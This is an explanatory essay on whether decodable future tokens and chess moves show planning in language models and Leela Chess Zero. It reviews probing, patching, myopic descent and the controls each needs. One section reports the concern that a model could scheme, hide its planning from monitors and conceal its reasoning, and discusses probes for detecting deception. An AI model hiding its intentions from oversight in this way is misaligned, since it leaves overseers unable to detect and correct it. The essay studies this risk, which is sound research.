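# Do decodable future tokens and chess moves show that a neural network plans ahead?

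## What does it mean for a network to represent the future?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point in a text, training scores the model only on the probability it gave to the next token. Yet researchers have trained simple classifiers that use the numbers inside the network at one word to predict, to some extent, words beyond the next one. Similarly, in chess, a classifier can often predict the best move for a player's next turn from what the network Leela Chess Zero computes for the current one.

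*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) considers two possible reasons why a language model's internal state contains information about future tokens. The information may be there only because the words in a text are related to one another, or the model may prepare it for later use even if this makes its present prediction somewhat worse. Neither is quite the same as planning, and to see why, it helps to know how such a network works and how researchers look inside it.

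### How a transformer produces its next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the network holds at one position after a given layer is the hidden state for that position and layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, describe each layer as adding its results to the vector it receives:

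new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for every position it can draw from and brings in a weighted average of their contents. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part transforms the contents of each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

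Because layers add to the hidden state, information can remain there after the network last uses it, or even if the network never uses it. A hidden state can affect the prediction at its own position and, through attention, predictions at later positions. Training reduces the sum of the losses at all positions, so a poor prediction at the tenth token can change the weights that produced the hidden state at the fourth. A model can therefore learn to compute something at the fourth token that helps only at the tenth, even though the loss at the fourth token measures only the prediction of the fifth.

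Leela is also a transformer, but its positions are the 64 squares of the board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network takes in one board and gives a probability for every legal move, with attention running between squares in all directions. The full Leela engine also uses a separate algorithm to search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without that search, so any looking ahead would have to happen within a single pass through its layers.

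### Reading a hidden state and changing it

A probe is a small model that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property from them. The simplest kind is linear:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W and b are numbers that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability for each candidate word. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new examples, the property is decodable from the hidden state. Barez and colleagues treat this as correlational evidence, because later layers may not use the information the probe found.

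Other tools change the network's internal state and record how its output changes. Activation patching starts with two inputs that differ in some detail, such as two chess boards identical except for one piece. The researcher runs the network on both, then runs it on the first again with one hidden state replaced by the corresponding one from the second. A large shift in the output means that this hidden state held information about the difference and that the output depended on it.

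Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. A finer version, amnesic probing, takes out only what a probe found. If w is the direction along which a linear probe reads a property, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and then checks whether the network's behaviour gets worse. In steering, the researcher adds a vector instead, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α sets the strength, and v is often the average hidden state on one kind of text minus the average on another.

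These interventions can support causal claims that a probe alone cannot, but their results can mislead. If an ablation changes nothing, the network may have used a second copy of the same information. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can produce the desired behaviour through a pathway that has little to do with the mechanism under study.

### Encoded, useful later, or shaping the present choice

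The statement that a network "represents the future" can mean three things, which are often confused. The weakest claim is that the future is encoded, meaning that a probe can read a later token or move from a present hidden state. A stronger claim is that the network would do worse at later steps without this encoding. The strongest is that the encoding shapes the present choice, so that putting a different future into the hidden state would change what the network chooses now.

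A probe might decode "Austin" from a model's hidden state at "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". The hidden state would then encode a future token, but the model may not use that encoding. When the model predicts the city's name, attention could draw on "capital" and "Texas", and the later layers could work out the answer from those words instead.

Suppose that ablating the representation of Austin at "Texas" stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later. The encoding then does help a later step. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to show what is still missing. The later word "Austin" makes no difference to the word right after "Texas", which is "is", because the model can predict "is" without representing the capital and would predict the same word if the sentence were about Ohio.

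Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". After "is", the model has to write "a" or "an", and the right article depends on a noun it has not yet written. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write "an", the later word has influenced the choice of the current one.

In one chess position from Jenner and colleagues, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black must capture the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with rook to h4. (Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook's move is the third.) Suppose a probe decodes "rook to h4" from the network's hidden states when the network is given this position. TheAI's hidden states could instead reflect a fact about the present board, such as a rook attacking squares around the black king. The network might choose the knight move using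 a rule of thumb about sacrifices near the king, without using the rook's later move. Jenner and colleagues take seriously this kind of possibility, such as a network learning to play a knight fork (an attack on two pieces at once) purely because of its geometric pattern.

The encoding could help a later step without shaping the present one only if the player could carry information from one turn to the next. A network with such a memory might pick the knight move by rule of thumb, store the rook move, and retrieve it once Black has captured. The stored move would be useful, but White would have played knight to g6 without it. Leela has no such memory, because it receives each board as a separate input and keeps nothing it computed on the first board when it reaches the third. If intervening on Leela's representation of the rook move changes the output, it changes the probability of the knight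 move.

This makes chess simpler than text in one respect, because we can rule out the explanation that the representation is there to help on a later turn. But it does not settle what the representation is about. An intervention at h4 might disturb a representation of the rook's future move or of some important fact about h4 in the current position.

### What could make a probe succeed

A probe may predict a later token well simply because the context makes that token predictable. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, but the model doesn't need to plan to continue the sequence. Its hidden state only has to contain the current number, and the probe can learn the rest of the pattern from its own training examples. Wu and colleagues warn that probing overstates what a network represents when the probe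 itself learns to do the task.

A probe can also succeed by reading something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which may rely mainly on the word's identity because the word usually determines the category. Similarly, a probe for "Austin" may be reading "Texas" and "capital". The risk is greater with more powerful probes, and Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the concern that a complex probe will infer features that the network does not use. A simple probe reduces this risk but does not remove it, because networks also encode properties that their task does not require. Ravichander and colleagues call this incidental encoding in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020).

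Wu and colleagues give two further explanations, in which later positions do use the hidden state. In the one they call breadcrumbs, the model computes a feature only because it helps with the present prediction, and the feature also turns out to help with later ones. If the text is a contract, for example, a feature that marks legal language is useful for predicting the next word and remains useful a paragraph later.

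The other is pre-caching, in which the model computes a feature because later positions will need it, even though it is irrelevant to the present prediction. The Texas sentence would be an example if training had led the model to look up "Austin" at "Texas" so that a later position could produce it. Wu and colleagues sometimes call such computation "deliberate" (their quotation marks). The word refers to what training rewarded and doesn't imply awareness.

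The remaining explanation is planning, for which Hanna and Ameisen require two things. First, the model must have a representation of a particular token or concept that causes it to produce that token or concept later than the next position. Second, the same representation must cause the model to write a context that suits what is coming. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a similar standard in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* and contrast planning with improvisation. In their example, the first line of a rhyming couplet ends in "grab it". A model that improvises writes the second line word by word and finds a rhyme, perhaps "rabbit" or "habit", only at the end, whereas a model that plans settles on "rabbit" first and chooses the earlier words to lead up to it. Both could produce the same line, so the text alone may not reveal which process wrote it.

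Pre-caching and planning are easy to confuse because in both cases the hidden state holds information that will matter later. The difference is that planning must affect the present output, while pre-caching need not, since it serves a later step. A model could pre-cache on every word it processes and still select each word without taking into account how the sentence will continue.

A model can also plan without pre-caching. If it represents "accountant" in order to choose between "a" and "an", the representation helps with the current prediction, so it doesn't meet Wu and colleagues' definition of pre-caching. Under their definitions it is closer to a breadcrumb, because the feature that helps with the article will also help with the noun. But unlike the feature for legal language, it represents one particular later word, and the model chooses the article to fit that word. The amount of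 pre-caching found in a model therefore neither establishes nor rules out planning.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies future events in stories, also cautions that future information in a hidden state may reflect anticipation or may be there because it helps with the current prediction. To make a stronger case for planning, researchers need to show that this information affects both the later target and the text that prepares for it.

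### Probes as a way of reading intentions

Much of the interest in this distinction comes from AI safety. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model could scheme without alerting the people or systems that monitor it if its planning never appears in its written output. Nainani and colleagues add that hidden planning could help a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning. Probes might help, because a tool that detects a model's future words might also detect its intentions.

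*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines probes in a setting where this hope is easy to test against the alternatives. Each prompt contains a factual statement and an instruction to respond truthfully, deceptively or neutrally. A linear probe then predicts the instructed response from the model's hidden states. A high score might mean that the model represents the false answer and that this representation drives what it writes. It might also mean that the hidden state still carries the instruction to deceive, which the probe has learned to combine with the fact. In that case, the probe could fail on a model that deceives without being told to, which is the situation a safety team would care about most.

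For this reason, Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to use probing results to evaluate alignment or safety. They accept probes for early detection and triage, where a reliable warning sign is useful even if nobody knows what produces the behaviour. A probe that finds nothing is also only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

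## How much of the future can be read from a hidden state, and what does a good score prove?

The weakest of the three claims, that a present hidden state encodes later tokens, is also the easiest to test. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Future Lens*, using GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model from 2021. They knew of no earlier work focused on decoding distant tokens from a single hidden state. In one of their examples, GPT-J continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to support the prediction of "New". Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether it also contains "York", the token after next, and perhaps later ones.

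### Decoding the token after next

The simplest method is a linear probe. Pal and colleagues trained one version to map the hidden state straight to a score for each token in the vocabulary. Another version predicts the hidden state that the network will have at a later position:

hidden state at "in", layer l → final hidden state at "New"

The network's own output step then turns the predicted hidden state into a token, which in this case should be "York".

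Pal and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran GPT-J on an unrelated phrase, such as "Tell me something about", replaced the hidden state at its last word with the one from "in", and checked whether the model wrote "New York City". Some phrases work better than others, so their third method replaced the phrase with ten vectors, called a learned prompt. They trained these vectors separately for each layer so that the patched model's predictions would match those of the original run.

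A prediction counted as correct when the method's top token matched the one GPT-J produced at that position. The learned prompt did best, with more than 48% accuracy at its best layers. For comparison, Pal and colleagues built a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, using counts from 900,000 documents. It correctly predicted 20.1% of the tokens after next. The linear probes were much closer to the bigram model than to the learned prompt. At layer 14, where the learned prompt was most accurate, it scored 47% when the last token of the context was short and 52% when it was long, while the probes scored between 24% and 27% in both cases.

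Accuracy fell slowly with distance. On names that span several tokens, the learned prompt correctly predicted the token after next 44% of the time, the following token 42% of the time and the one after that 37% of the time. Pal and colleagues describe these figures as similar to or slightly lower than their overall results.

The comparison between methods is uneven because the patched model receives more information than the linear probes. To predict "York", the probes receive only the hidden state at "in", while the patched model also receives the word "New", because Pal and colleagues append the tokens GPT-J actually produced before the target token. At the greatest distance they tested, the patched model receives three of these tokens. The extra tokens may explain why accuracy falls so slowly with distance, and may account for some of the learned prompt's lead.

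A fairer baseline would keep the learned prompt and the supplied tokens but patch in a hidden state from an unrelated text. Pal and colleagues report no such test, but their results across layers provide some of the missing evidence. The supplied tokens are the same whichever layer they patch, yet accuracy is highest in the middle layers, so hidden states from those layers seem to contribute something that early ones do not. The drop in the later layers is harder to interpret. Pal and colleagues suggest that the middle layers encode the tokens further ahead, because accuracy on the next token itself peaks at the last layer. However, a late patch also leaves fewer layers in which later positions can use the patched hidden state through attention.

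The learned prompt's accuracy in predicting the token after next also rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next token, from 26% when that confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues take this as a reason to trust the method when the model is confident. But we would expect the same pattern if much of the success came from stock phrases and other predictable text, where even a crude method can guess what comes next.

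In the best-known example from *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), GPT-J uses a learned prompt to decode "Back to the Future" from a layer 25 hidden state after "Marty McFly from". Pal, Sun and colleagues write on the project page that by this point the model "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future". But GPT-J both produces the hidden state and decodes it, and its weights contain the film's title. The hidden state might hold only "Back" and the idea of a film, which could be enough for GPT-J to fill in the rest during decoding.

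### A score of 54% from the next token alone

Suppose that in some collection of text the next token settles the one after it 60% of the time, as "Los" usually settles "Angeles". A probe reads only the next token from the hidden state, gets it right 90% of the time and then names its usual successor. If the probe's errors are spread evenly, the share of tokens after next that it gets right is at least

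0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

Lucky guesses in the remaining cases can only raise this figure. If the errors are not spread evenly, the worst case is that they all fall where the next token determines the one after it, and the probe still scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. So a score near 50% need not show that the hidden state represents the token after next. The hidden state only has to contain the next token, which training rewards most directly, and the probe's weights can store the pairing of "Los" with "Angeles".

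The conditions in *Future Lens* are even more favourable to such a probe in one respect. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so a probe that read this prediction perfectly would never get the next token wrong. But the bigram model's 20.1% suggests that the next token alone determines the one after it much less often than in the example. The linear probes, at around 25%, do only slightly better than the bigram model. The learned prompt does much better, at 48%, but the bigram model is a weak baseline. A language model that saw "New" and the last few words before it would probably beat 20.1% too, without access to any hidden state from the original run.

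### Properties of the whole answer

Later studies looked much further ahead than four tokens. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict properties of a model's entire answer from its hidden states on the prompt, before it wrote anything. They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the base version of each.

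The six properties were the length of the answer, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal that would appear in a story, the multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether it would judge a factual statement correctly. Dong and colleagues had each model answer thousands of prompts, always taking the most probable token, and labelled the answers. Their probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer.

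The rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.80 to 0.85 in the tuned models and 0.41 to 0.64 in the base models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the probe put all the answers in the right order. For the number of solution steps, the correlation was 0.63 to 0.84 across all eight models. On the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the four animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the two yes-or-no properties.

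The probes also worked on new datasets, though less well. When Dong and colleagues trained a length probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another, the correlation in the tuned models fell to between 0.47 and 0.64. This makes it unlikely that the probes had only memorised quirks of one dataset.

Dong and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the 54% example. They point out that if a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe could predict "oui" or "non" over "yes" or "no" just by detecting French. They therefore had the model give an explanation before its multiple-choice answer, and removed stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words. The first token of the response should then reveal little about the property.

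Even with these precautions, a probe could still take a larger shortcut by relying on the prompt itself. One multiple-choice question says that Sammy wants to go where the people are and asks where he might go, and one of the options is "populated areas". After reading the question, the model may already represent which option fits. A probe could use that information to predict the model's final answer, even if the model didn't use it while working through its explanation. Similarly, a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer answer than a question about a date, so a probe could predict the answer's length from features that describe the question.

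Because the models always took the most probable token, the prompt determined each answer, so a powerful enough predictor could in principle work out every property of the answer from the prompt alone. A good score therefore shows that the hidden states make the property easy to extract. Dong and colleagues go further and count any non-trivial prediction as response planning. This is a much weaker standard than Hanna and Ameisen's, which also requires the representation to shape the text before the target.

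Dong and colleagues also applied the probes while the model was writing its answer. Accuracy started high, dipped in the middle and rose towards the end. They interpret this as a global plan, followed by local word choice and then refinement. The rise has a more ordinary explanation, which they partly acknowledge. As the text accumulates, it contains more information about how it will end. The dip shows that the information becomes harder for these probes to read, but not whether the model had been using it.

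In another experiment, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers or to say which animal they would choose. The base models did about as well as chance or worse, and the tuned models were only slightly better. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about their answers than they can report. But the probes had trained on many labelled examples of exactly this task, while the tuned models had only an instruction.

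### The coming paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the content of the next paragraph from a model's hidden states. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, write up to a million texts and saved its hidden states at the breaks between paragraphs. They define planning as decodability, so a model plans at the scale of a paragraph if a researcher can decode paragraph-sized content before the model generates it. However, they warn that a complex probe might infer plans that are not there.

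One of the decoders Pochinkov and colleagues used works much like the patching in *Future Lens*. They gave a fresh copy of the model a paragraph break with no text before it, replaced the hidden states at the break with the saved ones, and had the model generate text. The other decoder is a linear map from the saved hidden states to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate system, SONAR, turns into text.

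They compared each decoded paragraph with the original by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two texts match in meaning, with a maximum of 1. The patched copy scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A model given only the blank context scored 0.20, and one given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. The original model scored 0.82 when it regenerated the paragraph with all the earlier text available.

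The linear map recovered the subject more often than the patched copy did, but recovered details less often. A language model acting as judge found that the linear map produced a paragraph on a related subject, or a closer match, 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the patched copy and 4% for the blank context. The patched copy shared details with some supporting facts in 15% of cases, compared with only 3% for the linear map. Even the regenerated paragraphs did so in only 79% of cases.

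One original paragraph describes a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015. The paragraph decoded with the linear map describes a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019. The patched copy's text also describes a conference, but has blanks for the year, location and field.

Decoding therefore recovers the topic best. However, consecutive paragraphs usually share a topic, and the prompts in this study specified a title and a list of subjects to cover. A feature for poetry could therefore be a breadcrumb, like the feature for legal language in a contract, which helps predict the next token and also happens to help predict later ones.

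Pochinkov and colleagues also tested a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, on texts whose topic changed between paragraphs. In one text, the first paragraph was about blockchain and the second about Mayan architecture. Over 20 such pairs, the average similarity between the decoded text and the second topic was 0.12 at tokens before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model is relatively myopic and forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches it.

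But their method might miss an earlier plan, because a copy of the model that receives a hidden state from the middle of a paragraph will continue that paragraph, whatever else the hidden state contains. In a follow-up, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced earlier tokens with a paragraph break. When they did this five tokens before the real break, the similarity to the second topic was already 0.45, which fits a model that looks up the next topic whenever it reaches a break. The effect varied widely from token to token, and they say that inserting a break does not generally produce it.

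A linear map trained to predict an outline of the full text from the hidden states at the end of the prompt recovered little beyond the general subject. The predicted outline matched the subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but it shared even minimal details with the actual outline only 24% of the time. For a text about the small extinct human species *Homo floresiensis*, the predicted outline began with the discovery of small dinosaurs.

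### Measuring shared information without a probe

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as on the network. To avoid this, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, train a compressor to turn the hidden states a model computes on the opening part of a text, the prefix, into one of a limited set of codes. A separate compressor does the same for the final hidden state behind each token the model then generates. Both compressors learn only to reconstruct the hidden states they receive, so nothing is trained to predict the future from the present.

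The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here A is the code for the prefix and B is the code for a later token. The sum is zero if the codes are independent, and it grows the more one code reduces our uncertainty about the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each result by the largest value in the same experiment, so their figures show trends within a task but cannot be compared across tasks. They do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

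They trained small models from scratch on two artificial tasks. In one, the model learned to continue sentences from an invented grammar. The information the prefix shared with the generated tokens fell quickly with distance, and by the eleventh token it was about a fifth of what it was for the first.

In the other task, the models received the connections of a network of numbered nodes in random order and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. The information did not fade in the same way here. When the path had two intermediate nodes, the prefix shared more information with the second than with the first. Training the models to predict several tokens at once, in addition to the usual training, made no consistent difference.

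This result matters for the 54% example. Suppose the prefix codes were informative about the second intermediate node only because they were informative about the first, which predicted the second. Such a chain cannot add information, so the codes could not share more information with the second node than with the first. The explanation that works for "New York" therefore does not seem to work here, though the argument is not conclusive because the codes discard some detail.

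Still, the prefix may hold facts about the graph but not a chosen path. The last intermediate node must be a neighbour of node 2, and the prompt lists node 2's neighbours. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the second node may be less uncertain for this reason, although they also compare the pattern to a person working backwards from the goal.

### What each control can rule out

Researchers have four main ways to check whether a good score reflects something the network represents about the future. Each deals with a different alternative explanation.

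One control is to train the same probe on a randomly initialised network, which has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Its hidden states still depend on the input, because each layer mixes and transforms it even when the weights are random. If the probe does just as well on this network, the score reflects the input and the probe, and is no evidence that training produced a representation of the future. Jenner et al. used this control for their probe on Leela. Pal et al., Dong et al. and Pochinkov et al. do not report it.

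Dong and colleagues' comparison of layers is the closest substitute for an untrained control. Their probes for length and solution steps were weak in the early layers and best in the middle ones, which they take as evidence of learned computation "rather than simple statistical correlations". The comparison suggests that the network's processing makes these properties easier to read. But neither this comparison nor an untrained control can distinguish a plan for the answer from a feature of the question, because a network that only worked out how difficult the question is could show the same pattern across layers and also outperform an untrained network.

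A control task checks whether a probe is powerful enough to score well by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have represented these random labels, so a probe that learns them must be memorising. A much higher score on the real task than on the control task suggests that the probe isn't just memorising arbitrary pairs. It may still have learned regularities of language, because a probe too simple to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairs may still learn common ones, such as "Los" and "Angeles".

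None of the three decoding studies reports a control task, but Dong and colleagues show that their probes stop improving at a small size, between about 8 and 32 hidden units depending on the property, which makes memorisation less of a worry. A control task could be misleading for the patching methods. Ten trained vectors could hardly teach GPT-J to follow "Los" with an arbitrary word, so the learned prompt would score poorly on the control task, which would make its results look trustworthy. But GPT-J's own weights would still supply the knowledge that "Angeles" follows "Los", so the patched hidden state would not need to contain it.

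For the 54% example, the most relevant control is a baseline that uses only the text, or only the network's prediction for the next token. If a probe on the hidden state does no better than this baseline, its score is not evidence of anything further. The baseline's strength also matters. A hidden state is computed from the text and so cannot contain more information about the future than the text does, so a strong enough text-only predictor will always match the probe. The useful comparison is with a predictor about as powerful as the probe. If the probe does better, the network has already done part of the computation needed to predict what comes later. It may have done so because that computation helps with the present prediction, as in the breadcrumbs explanation, which Wu and colleagues tested by changing how models train.

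Pal and colleagues' bigram model is a baseline of this kind, but a weak one, and they used it only for the token after next. Dong and colleagues compare their classification probes with random guessing, which doesn't measure how well the labels can be predicted from the prompt alone. They would need to train a text classifier on the same prompts and labels. Pochinkov and colleagues' blank-context baseline doesn't include the earlier text, so a decoder that recovers only the document's topic will easily beat it. The versions that include five or ten tokens of the real paragraph provide a helpful scale, but they don't measure what the earlier text predicts either, since those tokens come from the paragraph being predicted. A suitable test would apply the same kind of linear map to the previous paragraph and compare its score with 0.55.

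Finally, researchers can test pairs of prompts that have the same next token but differ in the token after it. GPT-J should predict "New" after both "Madison Square Garden is located in" and "The French Quarter is located in", but the following token is "York" for the first prompt and "Orleans" for the second. A probe that reads only the next token cannot tell these apart. If a probe succeeds on many such pairs, the hidden state must contain more than the next token, but the extra information could be the name of the building or district rather than the city. Pal and colleagues do not test such pairs, and Dong and colleagues have no equivalent test for whole answers.

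Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used a path-finding task in which each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with either. On graphs the model solved, they measured how much information the prefix shared with the correct path the model did not take, and divided it by the information shared with the decoy. For the normally trained models, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. The prompt lists the connections of all three paths, so the difference is hard to explain as a mere record of the input. It suggests that the network distinguishes paths that reach the goal from one that doesn't. But because the model didn't take the alternative path, this information cannot represent what it went on to write, and the ratio does not show whether the model weighed that path before choosing.

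Pochinkov and colleagues also ran a matched comparison. They asked a model for a paragraph about cleaning a house, followed by one about either a kidney disease or monster trucks. At the break between paragraphs, they combined hidden states from the lower layers of one run with those from the higher layers of the other, then checked which topic the model wrote about. Layers 25 to 35 out of 42 had the most effect on the topic. Because the first paragraph has the same subject in both runs, the decoder cannot succeed by reading the topic of the current paragraph. But the prompt had already named the second topic, so the hidden state at the break may contain "monster trucks" because the network has just retrieved that instruction. The first word on the new subject comes immediately after the break, so predicting the next token would be enough to explain the retrieval.

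Better prompts would not fully remove this difficulty. If two texts are identical up to some point, so are a language model's hidden states there, and no probe can use them to predict how randomly sampled tokens will make the texts diverge. Hidden states can differ only if the preceding texts differ, and a probe could always be reading whatever makes those texts differ.

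## How could training make a model prepare for later tokens?

A model can learn to prepare for later tokens because the loss at each position also trains the earlier hidden states that that position draws on. janus (2023) made this point informally in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Wu and colleagues formalize it and present a training method that removes the incentive to prepare.

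### Which losses train which computations

The gradient of the loss describes how the loss would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. Each training step uses it to move the weights a little in a direction that lowers the loss. For a text with n positions, the loss is a sum:

ℓ = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Here ℓⱼ is the expected loss of the prediction at position j. To see where the gradient comes from, Wu and colleagues imagine that the network has a separate copy of its weights at each position, with θ₁ at the first, θ₂ at the second and so on. Attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, so ℓⱼ depends on θ₁ to θⱼ and on nothing later. In a real transformer all the copies are the same weights, θ, and the gradient adds up the effects of changing each copy:

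∇ℓ = Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j

The term for a pair (i, j) measures how a small change to the computation at position i would affect the loss at position j. With three positions, there are six terms. The terms (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) improve each position's own prediction, while (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3) adjust an earlier computation to improve a later prediction.

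Only the terms with i < j can reward pre-caching. If a feature is irrelevant to the prediction at position i, computing it there does not lower ℓᵢ, so the term (i, i) does not reward it. If a model learns to look up "Austin" at "Texas", for example, the reward comes from the term that links "Texas" to the loss at "is", where the model predicts the city.

A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the form (i, i) and 2,016 with i < j, but these counts don't measure how much each group matters. Wu and colleagues compared the sizes of the two groups in Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The part of the gradient that serves each position's own prediction was consistently larger than the part that serves later ones. They conclude that the immediate prediction dominates training. But a smaller gradient can still build up a feature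 if it keeps pointing the same way over many training steps, so this comparison doesn't rule out substantial pre-caching.

The terms with i < j act only through hidden states, because the training text is fixed. Whatever the model predicts at "Texas", its next input is the word that actually follows. Training can therefore reward the model for storing "Austin", but not for steering a sentence towards an ending that is easy to predict. janus calls this property consequence-blindness, and warns that it partly fails to hold when the training data includes text written by language models.

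### Training for the present only

Wu and colleagues call a model myopic if the computation at each position is the best one for that position's own loss, given what the earlier positions have already computed. If each position had its own weights, this would mean that

θ̃ᵢ minimises ℓᵢ(θ̃₁, …, θ̃ᵢ₋₁, θᵢ) for every i

Shared weights make the definition harder. If we simply chose θ to minimise ℓᵢ, we would be changing the earlier hidden states as well as the present computation, and so would be rewarding pre-caching again. Wu and colleagues therefore hold the past fixed:

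θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all choices of θ

Here, the same weights produce the past hidden states and must also be the best weights for the present predictions given those states.

A model that is myopic in this sense can still take the future into account. janus distinguishes a model that ignores the future from one that merely gives no weight to its later predictions. The second kind may still work out later tokens when that helps it predict the present one, as it would when predicting the next move in a chess game. Myopic training therefore removes the reward for pre-caching but still rewards planning that helps predict the present token, such as working out "accountant" in order to predict "an".

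To train such a model, Wu and colleagues use myopic descent, which is ordinary gradient descent without the terms for i < j. When a later position attends to an earlier one, it receives a copy of the earlier hidden state that is detached from the gradient, so training treats its values as constants. The loss at the later position still trains the attention weights that read the copy. The model can therefore learn to use earlier hidden states better, but the later loss can't train it to make those states more useful.

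The effect of stopping the gradient depends on where it stops. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a version that stops it one step later, after the attention weights have processed the earlier hidden state. Those weights then learn only from each position's attention to itself. This rules out pre-caching, but it also makes it harder for the model to learn to use information from earlier tokens, so a model trained this way could do worse for reasons other than a lack of preparation.

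### When myopic descent finds a myopic model

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic descent leads to a myopic model under certain conditions. Let f(θ̃, θ) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) be the total loss when the weights θ̃ compute the past and the weights θ compute the present. Each step of myopic descent changes the weights as follows:

new θ = θ − η ∇_θ f(θ̃, θ), with θ̃ set equal to θ

The gradient here covers only the second argument, the weights in their present role, and η is the step size. For some η above zero, these steps converge to weights that satisfy the definition of a myopic model, provided that f has three properties:

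- It is smooth, which means that its gradient never changes faster than some constant L times the change in the weights.
- It is strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount σ. A function like this has exactly one minimum.
- It is forward-biased. Roughly, the loss must depend more on the weights in their present role than on the same weights in their past role.

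Forward bias prevents the training target from moving away as the model approaches it. Suppose the present loss is lowest when the weight used now is twice the weight used in the past. If the weight is 1, the target is 2. A training step moves the weight to 1.1, but past computation also uses the new weight, so the target becomes 2.2 and the gap grows from 1 to 1.1. Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers because past computation affects a prediction only through attention, while present computation affects it through both attention and the MLP.

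With forward bias, a small enough step brings any two different settings of the weights closer together, so repeated steps converge to a single point. At that point the gradient for the present computation is zero, and strong convexity guarantees that the weights are the best possible for that computation.

But strong convexity does not hold for real transformers. If we swap two neurons in an MLP layer, along with all their connections, the network computes the same function with different weights. Any minimum therefore has copies elsewhere, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites an estimate that the number of copies grows factorially with the width of the network. Ten neurons can be put in more than 3.6 million orders. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists reordering attention heads as another such symmetry.

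So the theorem suggests that myopic descent is a sensible method, but it doesn't guarantee that myopic descent will find the best myopic model, or any myopic model, when applied to a real transformer. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the best model either. Experiments can only compare the two models that training produced, and some of the difference between them may not come from pre-caching.

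### Features that spread through shared weights

Under myopic descent, a model can also compute a feature where it seems useless because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a feature helps with the prediction at position 50, training will adjust the weights to compute it there, and the same weights may then compute it at position 4. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. The feature isn't pre-cached, because no later loss rewarded the model for computing it at position 4. It also isn't a breadcrumb in the strict sense, because it doesn't help with the prediction at position 4.

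They separate these influences by choosing one hidden state and dividing the gradient into three parts:

∇ℓ = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part of the gradient passes through the chosen hidden state and comes from the loss at that state's own position. The pre-cached part also passes through the hidden state, but comes from the losses at later positions. The shared part is everything that doesn't pass through the hidden state. Rofin and colleagues calculate it by treating the hidden state as a constant and computing the gradient that remains.

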